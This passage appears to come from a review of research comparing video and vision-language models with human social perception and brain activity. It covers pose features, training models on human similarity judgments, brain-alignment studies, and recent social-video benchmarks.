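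The study included three text embeddings from OpenAI, two of them labelled GPT-3. These systems received only captions of the clips, and they don't answer questions. A vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in words, would have to find the interaction in the pixels without a human captioner's help, which is harder. But it could use everything it had learned in training to answer a direct question, whereas the embeddings depended on a weighted sum fitted to 200 clips. The first difference should lower its score and the second should raise it, so the results for GPT-3 embeddings are a poor guide to how such a model would do. Garcia and colleagues left the comparison of larger language models with people on social visual tasks to future work.

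## Do later models still show the gap, and what narrows it?

Later work has narrowed the gap on human judgments, at least for the original clips. Two follow-ups from Isik's lab did this with existing models, one by adding body positions and the other by briefly training the models on human comparisons. Vision-language models now come close to people on some social tests and fall well short on others. There is much less evidence about the gap in the STS.

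### Twelve numbers about two bodies

Qin and Isik suspected that most vision models lack simple information about where each person is in 3D space and which way they are facing. They ran the clips through 4D Humans, a program that fits a 3D body to each person in a video. 4D Humans tended to place children too far away, so they corrected its depth estimates with a second program. This gave them 45 joints and landmarks per person, or 270 numbers per clip after averaging over frames. They used these numbers to predict five of the human ratings, with the same kind of linear mapping as the original study, and compared the results with those of 351 vision models.

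| Rating | Share of vision models that the joints beat | Average gain from adding 12 pose numbers to a vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial expanse | 93% | 0.06 |
| Interagent distance | 74% | 0.08 |
| Agents facing | 99% | 0.29 |
| Communicating | 76% | 0.15 |
| Acting jointly (which Qin and Isik call physical interaction) | 98% | 0.08 |

The joints predicted every rating better than the average vision model did, but with just 47 test clips, Qin and Isik report a significant lead only for facing (p = 0.04). A few models, probably including CLIP ViT-L/14, matched or beat the joints on facing.

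Qin and Isik used the joints to calculate twelve numbers that give the 3D position of each person's face and the direction it points. These did almost as well as the full set of joints, with an average loss of 0.03 in correlation. A version without depth lost 0.29, which makes sense because two people who look close together in a frame may be standing several metres apart. Adding the twelve numbers to the vision models' embeddings improved the average score on all five ratings. Models that already encoded more of this 3D information tended to predict facing better (r = 0.66 across models), but not spatial expanse (r = 0.00).

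Because Qin and Isik averaged the joints over time, these features contain almost no information about movement. They still predict ratings of facing and joint action better than nearly all the models, so poor handling of movement is unlikely to be the main reason vision models do badly on those ratings.

Qin and Isik conclude that most vision networks lack explicit 3D pose information, but one of their results suggests a slightly different reading. 4D Humans outputs the joint positions themselves, so most of the pose information must be somewhere in its network. Yet its internal embeddings predicted all five ratings worse than the average vision model did, so the information must be in a form that a weighted sum fitted to 177 clips cannot use. The same could be true of other vision models.

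### Training on human comparisons

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tried to change the models' embeddings directly. They showed 245 participants three of the clips at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. Each choice implies that the other two clips are more alike. They used 49,484 such choices to estimate how similar people find each pair of clips.

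They then trained several networks to arrange the clips in the same way, using this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\,\max\{0,\ d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\} - \beta\,\mathrm{corr}(d, d^{H})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two clips in the model's embedding, $k$ is the clip that a person picked as the odd one out, and $i$ and $j$ are the other two. The part with the maximum trains the model to match individual choices, and falls to zero once $k$ is at least 0.2 further from $i$ than $j$ is. The correlation part compares the model's distances with the human ones, $d^H$, over many pairs at once, which trains the model to match the overall arrangement of the clips. Garcia and Isik applied the correlation part only six times in each pass through the data, and raised its weight $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.7 during training. They changed fewer than 2 per cent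 of each network's parameters.

The main test used the 50 held-out clips. The measure, $R^2$, is the squared rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ones, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the original study. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, two recent video models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos, started well below the best caption embedding:

| Model | $R^2$ before training | $R^2$ after training |
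|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video) | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer (video) | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (image) | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE (video) | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| MPNet (captions) | 0.134 | not trained |

All the trained models except VideoMAE overtook the captions. But the captions' original lead was small, and only one of the 22 sentence models Garcia and Isik tested, MPNet, beat the untrained CLIP. The advantage after training is also small on the odd-one-out task, where V-JEPA 2 agreed with 71.7 per cent of the 368 human choices in the test set and MPNet with 70.4 per cent, a difference of about five choices.

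Garcia and Isik put the noise ceiling at 0.213 and conclude that little room for improvement is left. That ceiling is the square of about 0.46, the correlation expected between these judgments and a second set of the same size. As with the brain data, a perfect model could exceed this ceiling, with a correlation of up to about $\sqrt{0.46}$, or 0.68, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.46. The best trained model reaches a little over a third of that $R^2$. It predicts people's judgments nearly as well as a second group of people would, but a better model could still improve on it considerably.

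### Is the fault in the architecture or the training?

If a small amount of training on human judgments can double a network's $R^2$, its architecture was probably not what limited it. This training also helped networks that had first learned in very different ways, including CLIP, which doesn't receive the order of the frames. These results suggest that the gap comes mainly from how the networks were trained, at least for judgments of similarity. Architecture may still matter, because all five networks were transformers and another design might learn the same thing better or from fewer examples.

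The result gives some support to Isik's doubt about scaling, since more video of the usual kind had not been enough. V-JEPA 2 had learned from about a million hours of video, yet before the extra training it matched people less well than X3D-M, an older and more compact video network, which scored 0.124. But the improvement required only a different training signal for a familiar network.

Garcia and Isik tested whether human judgments taught the models anything that captions could not by training a copy of V-JEPA 2.1 on the similarities between MPNet's caption embeddings instead. This copy scored 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the version trained on human choices. They take this to rule out captions as the explanation for the improvement. The human judgments did add something, but the caption-trained copy still achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement, and it was unlikely to score much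 higher than MPNet itself, which scored 0.134. Much of what the video model lacked seems to be information that people can easily put into a sentence.

The training also improved performance on animations in which two simple shapes help, hinder or ignore each other. A classifier on top of V-JEPA 2.1 labelled each interaction as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Its accuracy was 55 per cent with the original network and 81 per cent after the training, close to the human agreement of about 83 per cent. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, although only the network had no training on the shapes; the classifier learned from 400 labelled animations. Both networks were tested with the same procedure, so the improvement comes from the training on human judgments of real people.

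All the training clips came from Moments in Time, and all 245 participants came through a US university's recruitment platform. Their average age was 19.5, and other groups might judge the similarity of scenes differently. After training, V-JEPA 2.1 improved at predicting valence and arousal but became slightly worse at predicting whether people were communicating. This decline matters because communication is the rating most closely tied to the STS, and Garcia and Isik tested the trained models on behaviour but not on brain responses.

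### Newer comparisons with the brain

Video models did better in a later brain comparison than they had in the original study. Al-Karkari, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Dynamics Matter for Neural Alignment?*, used scans of ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second clips. Video models predicted activity best in nearly every region, including the STS, where an image model had done best in the original study. The newer clips show everyday events in general, so a model could do well on them without being good at social interactions. Al-Karkari and colleagues also added a component for combining information over time to several image models. These hybrids scored lowest, which suggests that adding such a component to an image model is not enough.

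*Mid-level motion statistics as a model for social perception* returns to two-person clips and describes a model much simpler than a deep network. Its features measure how movements in different directions, or at different rates, occur together. They predicted both communication ratings and activity in the body area EBA and the posterior STS better than basic measures of motion did. So movement may matter more for communication and the STS than Qin and Isik's results on facing and joint action suggest.

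Different parts of the brain's response to a video may also need different kinds of model. In the electrode recordings analysed in *The Human Brain as a Dynamic Mixture of Expert Models*, activity at the back of the head first resembled the processing of still objects, then matched models that combine information about actions over time. Activity at the front best matched high-level action features that don't depend on timing. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) tested video models against macaque inferior temporal cortex, a ventral region that also carries information about how objects move, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

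### Asking the models directly

Vision-language models can be tested more simply, by asking them to rate a scene. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 138 social features, from crying to moral righteousness, in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*. They used 468 still images and 234 clips, mostly from Hollywood films and about ten seconds long. Ten people rated each feature in each scene. The main results come from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model than the one in the paper's title. It couldn't take video directly, so the researchers gave it eight frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. They averaged its answers over five runs.

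Across all features, GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for both images and clips. The average correlation for a single feature was 0.74. For the clips, one person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.66, and the averages of two groups of five people correlated at 0.81. GPT-4.1 therefore matched the average viewer more closely than one person did, but less closely than a small group. It did best on crying (0.93) and worst on ignoring someone (0.27). It also did worse than a single person on yelling and whispering, which are hard to detect without sound.

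Santavirta and colleagues then used the ratings to analyse brain scans of 97 people watching film clips. Maps of social perception based on the model's ratings looked almost the same as maps based on human ratings (r = 0.95), including in the STS. This doesn't mean that the model had closed the STS gap. The original study predicted brain activity from a model's internal embedding, whereas here the model replaced the human raters, and similar ratings will produce similar maps whoever gives them. Santavirta and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show whether the model processes scenes as the brain does.

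Several differences could explain why GPT-4.1 did so much better than the models in the original study:

- Film scenes are staged to make feelings and relationships clear, while McMahon and colleagues deliberately excluded staged clips.
- The transcripts supplied dialogue, while the original clips were silent.
- GPT-4.1 answered directly, with no need for a linear mapping fitted to 200 clips.
- It was also simply a newer model. GPT-4 Turbo, its predecessor in the same test, reached only 0.63 on the clips.

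Dialogue alone can reveal much about a social interaction. In *SOCIAL CAPTION*, Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about one-minute videos of social interactions. A small language model that saw only the transcript chose the correct answer from four options 64.6 per cent of the time. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2 per cent without the transcript and 82.1 per cent with it, compared with about 85 per cent for people. Dialogue therefore does not fully explain the strongest models' scores.

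### When the cues are mostly visual

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the words help very little. In each of 96 clips, two people spend 20 seconds discussing a light-hearted question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, and the viewer has to judge whether the two already knew each other. With sound and picture, the best model, a version of Gemini, was right 66.7 per cent of the time. The average person was right 60.9 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the people who saw each clip was right 71.9 per cent of the time. The difference between the model and the majority vote was not significant, but a test with 96 clips can detect only a fairly large difference.

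People scored about 4.5 percentage points higher when they could see the pair as well as hear them. The models' best score was the same with or without the picture. One version of Gemini improved slightly when the picture was added, but another fell from 66.7 to 57.3 per cent. The best video model was also heavily biased towards answering "stranger", recognising 91.7 per cent of the strangers but only 41.7 per cent of the pairs who knew each other. After allowing for this bias, it could tell the two groups apart about as well as the majority vote. Girard and colleagues conclude that the strongest models use voices well but make too little use of visible behaviour.

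The clearest recent evidence of a remaining gap comes from clips of young children with their caregivers, where much of the interaction is wordless. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, wrote questions about 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each. On the clips they made public, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba, answered 76.0 per cent correctly, against 87.5 per cent for people. The gap varied greatly with the type of question:

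| Type of question | Qwen3.5-27B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Context (age, place and main activity) | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| Attention to an object | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Shared attention | 62.0% | 93.2% |
| What happens at a given moment | 67.3% | 95.3% |
| The consequence of an action | 58.3% | 94.0% |

This looks a lot like the pattern in the original study, where vision models did well at judging the size of a scene and worse at judging what people were doing together. Here the model was slightly better than people at telling whether someone was attending to an object but did far worse at telling whether two people were sharing their attention. Huynh and colleagues also found that models tended to miss brief actions. Their main comparison included only two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and neither is among the largest.

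*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary results relevant to the robots that Isik and the press had in mind. People and models predicted which passers-by would interact with a robot carrying a tray. People who saw only moving skeletons reached an F1 score of 0.57 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The best vision-language model also reached 0.57, but it was given a real picture of the person, with cues such as where they were looking. Giving the larger models video did not consistently help.

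Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement on a different task in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a description of each of 673 people and asked it to predict how emotional, dramatic and novel that person would find a short Instagram video. Gemini's agreement with people was 0.14, compared with 0.29 between people. The measure also penalises a model for rating everything too low, which Gemini did. By ordinary correlation, which ignores such a shift, Gemini scored 0.38. Predicting one viewer's reaction is harder than predicting an average rating, and a model could fail at it while still understanding what the people in the video are doing.

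No published study appears to have run the original benchmark on the leading models of 2026. The closest is Garcia and Isik's test of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the same clips. Its embeddings predicted human similarity judgments with an $R^2$ of 0.128, just below MPNet's 0.134, but the model had received the human-written captions along with the frames.
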